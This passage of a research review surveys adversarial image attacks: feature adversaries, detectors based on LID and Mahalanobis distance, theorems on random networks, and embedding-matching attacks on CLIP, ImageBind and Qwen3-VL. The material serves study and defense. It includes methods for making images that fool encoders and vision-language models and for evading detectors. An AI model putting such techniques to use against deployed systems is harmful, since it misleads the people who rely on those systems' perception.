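To test this, they estimated LID at every layer of small image classifiers, using 20 or 30 neighbours from random batches of 100 clean images, and trained a simple detector on the estimates. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random adversarial image a higher adversarial score than a random non-adversarial one, so guessing gives 50%. Against the strongest attack they tried, the AUC was 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 99.24% on handwritten digits, but against a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 it was only 82.38%. Random noise of the same strength as the attack left LID roughly unchanged,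 so LID was not simply measuring whether the pixels had changed.

On CIFAR-10, the difference for label adversaries appeared only in the fully connected layers and was clearest in the last one, which gives the class probabilities. A feature adversary matched at FC7 has nearly the same class probabilities as its guide, so it would probably show little difference in that last layer.

LID is also less general than those figures suggest. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that it was ineffective for adversarial images made on a different network from the one under test.

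Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average in units of the data's own spread. Suppose photographs vary by about 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in another. A displacement of one unit is then trivial in the first direction and enormous in the second, although the Euclidean distance is the same. Lee and colleagues' score is

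M(x) = max over classes c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average representation of the training images in class c, and Σ describes how representations spread around their class averages. Apart from the factor of ½, each class's term has the same form as Sabour and colleagues' Gaussian score. But its centre is a class average, which no search has aimed at, and the spread comes from the whole training set.

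Lee and colleagues combined the scores from several layers and slightly adjusted each image to separate the groups further. On a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their detector reached an AUC of 95.84% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong label attack, compared with 82.23% for LID. LID had reached 98.94% against the same type of attack on Ma and colleagues' smaller, shallower network, so how far adversarial images stand out seems to depend heavily on the network. When Lee and colleagues tuned their detector only on a one-step attack, it still reached an AUC of 93.90% against Carlini–Wagner.

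### Newer encoders and newer tests

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to encoders trained on images and text together. It studied CLIP, which keeps image and text embeddings separate, and ALBEF and TCL, which also combine them in a fused embedding. These models' embeddings vary mostly along a few directions and are less evenly spread than those of an ordinary classifier. For CLIP, the embeddings of adversarial images had more of their energy in the directions that clean images use least. Reconstructions from the ten main directions of the clean data were also less accurate for adversarial images than for clean ones. Adversarial images also showed large shifts along some of the main directions.

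With ImageNet photographs and δ = 8, simple scores told adversarial images for CLIP from clean ones almost perfectly. The average distance to the ten nearest clean embeddings gave an AUC of 99.65%, LID 99.31% and Mahalanobis distance 96.62%. On ALBEF, the result depended on which embedding the attack aimed at:

| Score on ALBEF, ImageNet | AUC, attack on the image embedding | AUC, attack on the fused embedding |
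|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 98.60% | 51.92% |
| Estimated density | 96.78% | 66.83% |
| LID | 91.85% | 78.77% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.94% | 81.41% |

All of these scores use only the image encoder's output, except LID, which also uses the fused embedding. An attack on the fused embedding can evidently leave the image embedding looking fairly ordinary. When TCL was tested on matching Flickr photographs to captions, the nearest-neighbour AUC against the fused attack was 32.89%, worse than guessing. The adversarial images tended to lie closer to clean images than clean images do to each other.

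Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also argue mathematically that adversarial embeddings leave the manifold, but they assume an attacker who makes the distribution of embeddings as different as possible from the clean one. Under their assumptions, this attacker maximizes (z′ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z′ − z), where z and z′ are the embeddings before and after the attack. That expression grows fastest in the directions in which clean embeddings vary least, so the assumption about the attacker largely guarantees the conclusion. A feature adversary is instead found by reducing the distance to a natural representation.

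The set-against-set comparison proposed above already exists for label adversaries. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a collection of clean ones, using the layer before the class scores. One of their statistics measures spread as

V = (average similarity of an image to itself) − (average similarity of two different images)

and compares V for the two groups. To set a threshold, they shuffle the images between the groups many times and record how large a difference arises by chance, which keeps false alarms at about 5%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with δ = 4, ten adversarial images were enough for the spread test to raise the alarm every time. An established test that mainly compares averages did so only 29% of the time. Label adversaries can thus be centred roughly where clean images are and still be scattered differently,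 a difference that a test of single images around one guide could easily miss. Zhou and colleagues add that harmless changes in the data can also trigger their test, since it detects any difference in distribution.

How far an attack moves a representation is a separate question from whether the new representation looks natural. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) measured this movement in 48 small networks trained on handwritten digits, 45 of them with some form of robust training. Its displacement score is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed versions, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. Its recovery score is the share of perturbed images whose clean original is still among their ten nearest clean neighbours.

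Both scores conflicted with accuracy. Networks trained against one of the three attacks lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack, but their representations moved the furthest of the robustly trained groups. At the largest perturbations, only 30% of their images still had the original among their ten nearest neighbors. The weakness of this attack partly explains the mismatch. At the same nominal strength, it reduced an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 23.2 for the fast gradient sign method. The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one-step attacks on simple networks, and Ismalej and colleagues took their main measurements after compressing the representations to three dimensions.

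A low recovery score shows that an image's representation has moved away from its original neighbours, but it could now be close to those of other photographs or far from all of them. A feature adversary at FC7 would normally have a very low recovery score, because its representation is close to the guide's, and it could still be an inlier there.

### What the search asks for

Much of the disagreement arises because the searches had different targets. A search that targets only a label tends to leave the region of natural representations, because a huge range of representations leads to any given label and most of them resemble no photograph. The search can stay in that region when its target is a natural representation, because leaving it would usually count as an error.

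Small perturbations can move an embedding along the directions in which ordinary data vary, as well as along the neglected ones. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes a search that started from AI-generated pictures and moved their CLIP embeddings along the main directions of variation in a whole collection of embeddings. Pixel changes below 5% of the full range, or about 13 out of 255, moved the embeddings a long way while the pictures still looked much the same. This doesn't prove that the results were inliers, because an embedding could still overshoot the natural range along such a direction.

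*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives an extreme case of a search that constrains only the label. Borji changed images so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, while requiring the classifier to keep its original, correct answer, which it did with almost complete confidence. Detectors that relied on the classifier's outputs flagged none of these images, but a Mahalanobis detector that used its features flagged all of them, so the representations were still far from natural even though the labels were correct.

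The pattern has exceptions, though. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an attack on programs that distinguish real faces from generated ones. The attack aimed only to change the programs' verdict, so the researchers expected the altered images to have unusual features. On one of the programs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the other images with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Real photographs that had been JPEG-compressed lay further from the average real face than the adversarial images did. Features outside the natural region are therefore not a reliable sign of an attack, since harmless images can have them and a label attack can avoid them without being designed to. Distance-based detectors also generally fail, or become much less effective, when the attack takes them into account.

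Feature adversaries may be easier to detect when a detector examines several layers. Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) tried this on a face recognition network in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*. At each of 16 points in the network, they measured how far an image's representation was from a typical representation of each of 500 people. They then trained a small second network to use these 8,000 distances to tell normal images from adversarial ones. They trained it only on label attacks but found that it also detected feature adversaries made with Sabour and colleagues' objective.

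The car was still visible at Conv3 in the Caffenet reconstructions, which suggests why this could work. An altered image's FC7 representation may look natural by itself, but an ordinary photograph wouldn't normally combine a car's early activations with a dog's late ones. The 2016 tests examined one layer at a time, so they could not have detected that mismatch.

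## The same experiment on untrained networks

Before training, a network's weights are random, so it has learned nothing about cars or dogs. Sabour and colleagues ran their attack on an untrained Caffenet to see whether feature adversaries come from training or from the network's structure. The attack worked almost as well as on the trained network.

They tried two kinds of random weights. For the plain kind, they used the distribution that normally supplies Caffenet's starting weights. For the other, they made each layer's weights orthonormal, which means that the layer amplifies all the directions it responds to equally. A plain random layer is much less even. In a square one such as FC7, with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, some directions are amplified about twice as much as is typical and others hardly come through at all. These are the average distances that remained between the altered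 image and the guide, as a fraction of the original distance:

| Layer | δ | Trained | Orthonormal random | Plain random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Conv2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Norm2 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Norm2 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| FC7 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At FC7, the orthonormal network stays within 0.02 of the trained one at every bound. Plain random weights make the match harder, but the difference disappears as the bound loosens. Only Conv2 shows a lasting gap, with the trained network easier to attack.

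For the random networks, Sabour and colleagues reported only these ratios, without repeating the nearest-neighbour comparison or the inlier tests. The ratios also don't show how far apart the two photographs' representations were at the start, which may not have been far. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that a deep enough random network computes an almost constant function, so any two pictures produce nearly the same output. (ReLU networks, including Caffenet, replace negative activations with zero.) Caffenet is much shallower than that, but the result is a reason to report the raw distances too.

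### A linear version of the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed label adversaries to networks being too linear. To find out whether this also explains feature adversaries, Sabour and colleagues replaced the trained Caffenet with its linear approximation at the source image and solved

minimise ‖φ(s) + J(s)(x − s) − φ(g)‖² over images x, with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i

The images this produced never got closer to the guide at FC7 than 80% of the original distance, whereas the full search reached 12% with δ = 10. The two methods would have done about equally well if the network were nearly linear throughout the box of allowed images. Loosening the bound didn't reliably help, because a linear approximation usually gets worse further from the source.

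One linear approximation is not enough to find a feature adversary, but the test itself may cause part of the failure. If a unit at FC7 is well below the point where it switches on, a tiny change to the picture leaves it at zero. Its row in the Jacobian is therefore all zeros, and the linear model predicts that it will stay off however the picture is changed. An attack based on this model can switch off the car's units but can't deliberately switch on the dog's. Suppose that the two representations have the same length r and no active units in common. The squared distance between them is 2r², and switching off all of the car's units leaves r², so the distance falls only to 1/√2, or about 0.71, of its original value. That is not far below the 0.8 that Sabour and colleagues observed. This is a rough inference, and it assumes that their Jacobian included the step that sets negative values to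 zero. The full search recomputes its gradient at every step, so it can use the dog's units once they come on.

A label attack needs much less linearity than a feature attack. It only has to push one number, the gap between two class scores, past zero, and overshooting does no harm. The linearised feature attack could therefore fail on a network that is linear enough for a label attack. So the result counts against linearity as an explanation of feature adversaries, which is all that Sabour and colleagues suggest, but not as an explanation of label adversaries.

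### Counting dimensions

Another possible explanation that doesn't involve training is that FC7 has far fewer units than the picture has pixel values. A fibre is the set of all inputs that share one representation at a given layer. Max's fibre at FC7 must meet 4,096 conditions on 154,587 pixel values, so it should generally have 150,491 dimensions. It has even more where units are inactive, because an inactive unit only has to stay off, not reach an exact value.

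For a single layer, it is easy to find other members of the fibre by adding any pattern that the layer's weights cancel out. In *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same output. They exclude continuous inputs because this method makes the problem trivial. If every input and output is instead +1 or −1, and the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, collisions must still exist, but finding them can be hard. For random weights and a specially designed activation that flips back and forth many times, they proved that algorithms which fix the input values one after another almost never find two very different inputs that collide.

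Conv2 has more dimensions than the input, so there is little reason, from dimensions alone, to expect a second image with the same representation. The search still closed about a third of the distance there in the trained network and about a fifth in the random ones.

At FC7, the count explains why a vast number of inputs share Max's representation, but not why one of them lies so close to a photograph of a car. Even if infinitely many inputs shared that representation, all of them could be far from the photograph.

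With δ = 10, the pixel bound keeps the image within a Euclidean distance of 10 × √154,587 ≈ 3,900 from the source. If the car and dog photographs have a root-mean-square difference of 80 per pixel value, they are about 31,500 apart. Max's fibre would have to pass within 3,900 of the car, about an eighth of the distance between the photographs, and just as close to almost any other source.

Whether it does depends on what the layer responds to. Imagine two linear layers, each with 4,096 outputs and therefore with fibres of the same dimension:

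- One layer divides the picture into 4,096 blocks of about 38 pixel values each and outputs their averages. An attacker with δ = 10 can move each average by at most 10. Photographs differ mostly in their coarse structure, so the averages might typically differ by 60, and at least five-sixths of the distance would remain. To do better, the attacker would have to paint a visible, blurred dog over the car.
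- The other layer outputs 4,096 weighted sums of all the pixel values, with orthonormal random weights. The attacker only has to remove the part of the difference between the photographs that lies in the layer's 4,096 directions. For random directions, its length is about √(4,096/154,587), or 16%, of the whole difference. That comes to a change of about 13 at a typical pixel value, slightly more than the bound allows.

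These calculations are rough and use assumed differences between photographs, and Caffenet is not a linear layer. But they show that, with the same dimension count, an attack can be hopeless or nearly succeed. Random weights make a layer sensitive to fine patterns as well as coarse ones. Photographs have little power in the fine patterns, so a small change there can make up much of the difference between two pictures.

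### Theorems about random networks

Changing a label is an easier task, and mathematicians have proved that it requires only a small perturbation. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues concerns a random ReLU network f with a fixed number of layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The network takes in d numbers and produces one, whose sign is the label. Its weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero, scaled so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The number of units in the narrowest layer, counting the input, must be at least a certain power of the logarithm of the number in the widest layer, which is a mild condition for large networks.

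Choose any nonzero input x in advance, and a small probability of failure p (the narrowest layer must also grow with log(1/p)). With probability at least 1 − p over the random weights, one step along the gradient flips the sign of f, and the step η∇f(x) satisfies

‖η∇f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ c √(log(1/p) / d)

where c depends only on the number of layers. The proof, with x scaled to have length √d, goes roughly like this:

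1. The output f(x) is probably no larger than some constant. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given input, so most of the positive and negative contributions cancel.
2. The gradient probably has at least some constant length. If the slope stayed the same, a step of constant length would therefore be enough to flip the sign.
3. The slope does stay nearly the same in a fairly large ball around x. This is the hard part, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues show that in a wide network these jumps have little combined effect.

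A step of constant length is tiny compared with √d when d is large. For a picture of Caffenet's size, ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, perhaps 130. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture, would change each pixel value by only a third of a level on the 0–255 scale. However, the constant c grows exponentially with depth, so it can make the guaranteed distance much larger.

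Other theorems cover different random networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved a similar result for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one gradient step was enough in two-layer networks with many more units, and presented this as theoretical support for Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

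All of these results are for fully connected networks, whereas Caffenet is mostly convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends them to random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth. It uses the geometric fact that if each label covers a substantial share of a high-dimensional input space, nearly every input lies close to the border between labels. This proves that an adversarial perturbation exists but doesn't show how to find it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a single gradient step again finds one with probability at least 95%, under certain limits on the network's shape. The proof covers smooth activations, which exclude ReLU.

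Perturbations can't be much smaller than this in general. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proved that, in the limit of very wide random networks, the nearest input with a different label is usually at least about ‖x‖/√d away, up to logarithmic factors. A perturbation in a direction chosen without looking at the weights usually has to be much larger, a fixed fraction of ‖x‖, to change the label.

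These theorems don't cover feature adversaries, because they concern the sign of one output rather than the values of 4,096 activations. But Daniely and Schacham's proof shows that in a random layer with far fewer outputs than inputs, a small change to the input can push the outputs in any desired direction, even when many of the incoming units are off. This property carries over from layer to layer, so an attacker can shift the whole representation slightly in any direction.

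But the proof guarantees this only for input changes of length about √(ln d), up to a constant. For Caffenet's input size, that is about 3.5, on a scale where the picture has length 393. Copying an unrelated photograph's representation requires a much larger change in the representation. If each of the 4,096 activations changed by about 1, the representation would move a distance of √4,096 = 64. Caffenet also violates the assumption that layers keep shrinking, because Conv2 is larger than the input.

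### What training can still explain

Caffenet's architecture allows an image of one object to be made to match another at FC7 even when the weights are random and the network has no learned features. The fact that a car can be made to match a dog in the trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training gave it bad features. But training on ImageNet didn't remove such matches, even though it rewarded the network for telling cars from dogs.

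The weights still affect how easy a network is to match. The trained network was easier to match at Conv2 than either random one, so training seems to have made that layer more vulnerable. Fine-tuning Caffenet on visual styles seems to have had the opposite effect at FC7, where the search often stopped far from the guide even though the architecture was essentially the same. The trained and random networks had similar averages at FC7, but this doesn't prove that the matches arise in the same way in both.

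Training also affects label attacks, but how much depends on the data. De Palma and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest label change was almost the same in random networks and networks trained on handwritten digits. Training on CIFAR-10 photographs shortened that distance by about a factor of three.

Training also makes the copied representation meaningful. In the trained Caffenet, an image that matches Max at FC7 is labelled as a dog and its neighbours are images of dogs, whereas a random network's labels are arbitrary. It is unknown whether the copies in a random network would also resemble the representations of natural images. If they did, even that resemblance would be weak evidence about what a trained network has learned.

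## Matching embeddings in CLIP and ImageBind

The networks in the 2016 experiments had learned to sort photographs into fixed classes. Newer encoders learn from photographs with captions, which describe far more of a picture's content than a class does, but it is still easy to make one picture's representation match that of an unrelated picture.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose embeddings have the same length. Training on many captioned photographs teaches both encoders to give each photograph a high cosine similarity with its own caption and a low one with the others. ImageBind takes its image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and adds encoders for sound, thermal images and other data, which learn to place their inputs in the same space. Either system can perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without further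 training. It embeds a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each possible label and picks the caption most similar to the picture.

### Small changes, large moves

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, attacked ImageBind's image encoder, a vision transformer with 630 million parameters. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's representation using all the others. ImageBind's encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Salman and colleagues minimised the same squared distance as Sabour and colleagues, but did not limit the size of the perturbation. They relied on plain gradient descent to find a match before the changes became visible, which took between 3,000 and 25,000 steps, depending on the step size.

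Salman and colleagues' search worked on every image they tried, from three large collections. The unmodified ImageBind classified altered cat photographs as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda or a zebra, depending on the guide. They also matched images of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower to one photograph of a boy with a fish, and all of them received that photograph's label. The search also worked on smaller CLIP encoders and on five other kinds of vision transformer. The pixel differences were so faint that they had to be multiplied by 50 to be visible in print. However, Salman and colleagues report no overall success rate, and they show the size of the perturbation and the similarity reached only as curves for a typical example.

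*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) has firmer numbers for ImageBind, though its targets were captions instead of guide images. It paired 100 ImageNet photographs with random labels and ran projected gradient descent for 7,500 steps:

| Image and caption | Average cosine similarity | Classified under that caption |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, its own caption | 0.29 | 67% |
| Photograph, random caption | 0.09 | 0% |
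| Altered with δ = 1, random caption | 0.57 | 93% |
| Altered with δ = 4, random caption | 0.87 | 100% |
| Altered with δ = 16, random caption | 0.96 | 100% |

Changing each pixel value by at most one step made the images about twice as similar to a wrong caption as photographs are to the right one. Such a close match is suspicious because the embeddings of photographs are far from those of their captions. An image embedding with a similarity of 0.96 to a caption is therefore off-manifold in feature space. A search that targets another photograph's embedding doesn't have to leave the manifold.

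The attack also works on recent models that answer questions about pictures. These usually give their language model a list of vectors, one for each region of the picture, instead of a single embedding. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, matched each of the source's vectors to the guide's vector at the same position. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the guide's object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source's object was. With δ = 4, Qwen3-VL confirmed the guide's object in 80.6% of 469 image pairs, but the replacement was complete in only 38.2%. With δ = 8, the figures were 98.3% and 64.4%. The model sometimes combined the two pictures, describing the guide's cat as lying on the source's stone steps.

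### Null and normal directions

To explain why such small changes are enough, Salman and colleagues examined the encoder's Jacobian. A singular value decomposition splits it into 1,024 pairs of directions. Moving the picture one unit along the i-th input direction moves the embedding sᵢ units along the i-th output direction, where sᵢ is the i-th singular value. These input directions span what Salman and colleagues call the normal space. At least 149,504 independent directions remain, and they span the null space, in which small changes hardly affect the embedding.

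For example, an encoder might take a picture with two pixels, of brightness a and b, and output the single number 5(a − b). Brightening both pixels equally doesn't change the output, so that is the null direction. Brightening one and darkening the other equally is the normal direction, with a singular value of 5√2, or about 7.1. If the source is (100, 100), with output 0, and the guide is (200, 190), with output 50, then the altered picture (105, 95) matches the guide's output exactly. Its pixels each differ from the source's by only 5, whereas the guide's differ by 100 and 90.

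If the model also has a weak second output, 0.05(a + b), the match is no longer perfect, because this output is 10 for the source and the altered picture but 19.5 for the guide. The alteration still reduces the distance to the guide from 50.9 to 9.5, because most of the original distance was in the strong direction. Removing the remaining distance would require large, visible changes in brightness.

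In ImageBind, a few singular values were much larger than the others. Salman and colleagues also found that the embedding changed about 100 times as fast along the directions their search followed as along random directions, and about 10,000 times as fast as along directions in the null space. If the encoder were equally sensitive to all 1,024 normal directions, the first ratio would be at most √(150,528/1,024), or about 12. A ratio of 100 implies that roughly 15 directions as strong as the search's would account for the total sensitivity.

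This description holds only near a given image. Salman and colleagues describe the inputs that share an embedding as flat pieces joined together, but acknowledge that this is approximate because a transformer's attention step is not piecewise linear. They also found that an altered image has noticeably different singular values from its source, so altered images may be unusual in how their embeddings respond to changes in the image, even if the embeddings themselves look natural.

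Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, used a related difference to detect attacks on a robot's navigation program. Random noise changed the embeddings of altered images much more than those of the originals. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) reduced the success of caption attacks on ImageBind to near zero by first redrawing the images with a generative model. But matches can be made more robust. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, JPEG compression cut the attack's success on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but when the search took compression into account, 88% of the compressed images still fooled the classifier.

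### How linear is the encoder?

Salman and colleagues say that their search succeeds because the linear approximation works well. This is consistent with the failure of the linearised attack on Caffenet, which used a single Jacobian throughout. Their search uses gradient descent, which recomputes the gradient at every step, so the approximation has to hold only over a very short distance.

Salman and colleagues' direct evidence of linearity is more limited. The singular values correctly predicted how fast the embedding changed close to the source. The embedding also changed roughly linearly along a straight line from the source to the altered image, but that line came from the search, and the Jacobian at the source might not have identified its direction.

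The encoder may still be easier to linearise than Caffenet. CLIP's embedding comes from a final linear projection, so it has no switched-off units like those that may have hampered the linearised attack at FC7. The attack also has to match only a quarter as many numbers, and smaller perturbations should keep the network closer to its linear approximation. These explanations are plausible, but Salman and colleagues didn't run the 2016 test on CLIP or compare layers of one encoder. Solving the one-Jacobian problem on both networks, with the same bounds and at several depths, would show how much the architecture and the layer matter.

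### Collisions between ordinary photographs

Some pairs of photographs have nearly the same CLIP embedding without any perturbation. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

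The differences that CLIP missed fell into nine groups, including direction, number, viewpoint and written text. Tong and colleagues then tested ten CLIP-type encoders on matching two similar pictures to two captions. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two of the groups, colour and the state of an object. The best encoder matched 39.3% of the pairs correctly, and the largest, with 5 billion parameters, matched 33.3%.

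These collisions are much milder than a car with a dog's representation, since they mostly concern details. Captions presumably seldom mention which way a dog is facing, so training gives CLIP little reason to record it. The architecture doesn't make this loss inevitable, since *un²CLIP* (2025) describes a retrained CLIP that gets some of these cases right where the original fails. Tong and colleagues searched for extreme disagreements between two encoders, so their pairs show that natural near-collisions exist but not that they are common. The pairs still matter for interpretation because both pictures are ordinary photographs, which no test for unnatural pixels or embeddings would flag.

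Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed collisions that are exact, but these have a different cause. Many systems shrink a picture before passing it to the encoder. When the common bicubic method halves the width, each new pixel is a weighted sum of eight neighbouring old ones, with weights in the proportions −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9, −3. Suppose someone adds 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four adjacent, suitably aligned pixels. For the new pixel centred on them, the changes add up to

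29 × 1 − 111 × 3 + 111 × 3 − 29 × 1 = 0

and they cancel for the neighbouring new pixels too. A stronger version of the pattern, repeated over several rows, draws a visible mark that disappears completely when the picture shrinks. In one example, a picture with three marks and a picture with two became identical, bit for bit.

Cakiroglu and colleagues made 45 such pairs for three vision-language models. Their method works for 17 of the 20 resizing set-ups they examined, and they proved that it can't work for the other three. The collision happens before the first layer, so it would occur with any weights and is not evidence about learned features. Such collisions are rare in practice. When the team resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size, they obtained 48 pairs, only eight of which had clearly legible marks.

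The embeddings that Salman and colleagues matched are close to their guides' embeddings but not identical, so some later program could tell them apart. The remaining difference may contain a trace of the source, even though the zero-shot classifier doesn't use it.

### Does a match hold in another encoder?

If two encoders represented pictures in the same way, an image that matches a caption in one should also match it in the other. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* tested this with δ = 16. ImageBind is built on OpenCLIP's vision transformer, and images made to match a caption in either one received that caption's label from the other 100% of the time. On an OpenCLIP encoder with a convolutional architecture, the success rate was 0%. A single image could match its caption in both architectures only when the search attacked both at once.

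*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) started from a white canvas instead of a photograph. It tried random changes to single colour values and kept those that increased the similarity to a target. After less than 1% of the values had been changed, the intended caption was the closest of 1,000 in OpenCLIP's embedding space for 94.1% of the images. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the targets were average embeddings of ImageNet classes, and the success rate was 85.8%. The images looked like blank canvases with a few coloured dots, and those made for one encoder transferred only weakly to the other.

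In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) altered photographs to match a caption in CLIP, then tested them on a separate ResNet-50 classifier with ordinary training. They measured how much the classifier's score for the target class rose compared with its scores for 16 random classes. An even blend of the source with a real photograph of the target scored about 5.4 on this measure. The altered images scored less than 0.4 at δ = 4, and those made with standard CLIP scored about 0.8 even at δ = 64, a very loose bound. A greater gain in CLIP similarity didn't predict a higher score on this measure. Images made with robustly trained versions of CLIP scored up to 5.24 at δ = 64.

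### Do large models see the same world?

These failures seem to contradict the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, regardless of architecture or data type. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

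Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, compared eight models on ImageNet photographs using a score based on shared nearest neighbours. The trained models agreed substantially, apart from one included as a contrast, while untrained models with the same architectures scored below 0.01. Training therefore produces this agreement, even though feature matching also works on untrained networks. The agreement also depends on what a picture shows. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), the alignment between vision and language models fell substantially when the researchers removed objects or other meaningful content from the pictures.

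Researchers dispute how far the agreement extends. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After correcting for this, they found that models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed this convergence because it was applied to the best score over many layers. Other recent results suggest that models share more than neighbours. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 vision and language encoders agree substantially on the directions between items, even where the items' positions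 differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that changes to internal activations affect outputs in approximately the same way in language and vision models, up to a rotation.

A result by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, helps to show what the failed matches imply. They considered two networks whose representations differ only by an invertible linear map Q, so that φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ₁(x) for every image x, and which compute the same outputs. Any perturbation of the pixels then has exactly the same effect on both. It follows that if φ₁(x) = φ₁(g) for an altered image x and a guide g, then

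φ₂(x) = Q⁻¹φ₁(x) = Q⁻¹φ₁(g) = φ₂(g)

so the match must carry over. If Q is a rotation, even an approximate match carries over equally well, because rotations preserve distances.

Images matched in CLIP often don't match in other encoders, so no such map can relate the encoders on all images. But the evidence for convergence comes from natural data, and two encoders can agree closely on photographs while responding differently to faint patterns that photographs hardly contain. The convergence hypothesis can still hold for natural images, but it doesn't imply that an encoder's embedding must describe the content of every picture it receives. Tong and colleagues' image pairs also show that CLIP and DINOv2 can disagree sharply about ordinary photographs, at least about their details.

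Chen and colleagues use such disagreement to detect attacks. They train a model on clean pictures to judge whether one encoder's embedding is compatible with those of several trusted encoders, and treat a poor fit as a sign of manipulation. This check should be able to catch a match that holds in only one encoder. An attacker who knows which encoders are involved could try to match all of them at once, as the joint attack did with two OpenCLIP architectures.

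## Model metamers: images matched from noise

A feature adversary stays close to its source photograph, so it reveals only the part of a fibre near that photograph. A search that starts from random noise is not confined to that part. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions started from noise but penalised images that looked unlike photographs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, dropped the penalty and asked people what they saw. People mostly couldn't tell what the images showed when the search had matched a late layer.

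The word "metamer" comes from colour vision. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, write that such matches led to the discovery that we don't sense wavelengths directly. Similarly, a model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network.

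### From static to a match

Feather and colleagues minimised the distance between the two images' representations, divided by the size of the photograph's representation, with no bound on the perturbation. They started from a mid-grey image with faint added noise (a standard deviation of about 13 on the 0–255 scale) and took 24,000 gradient steps, halving the maximum step length every 3,000 steps.

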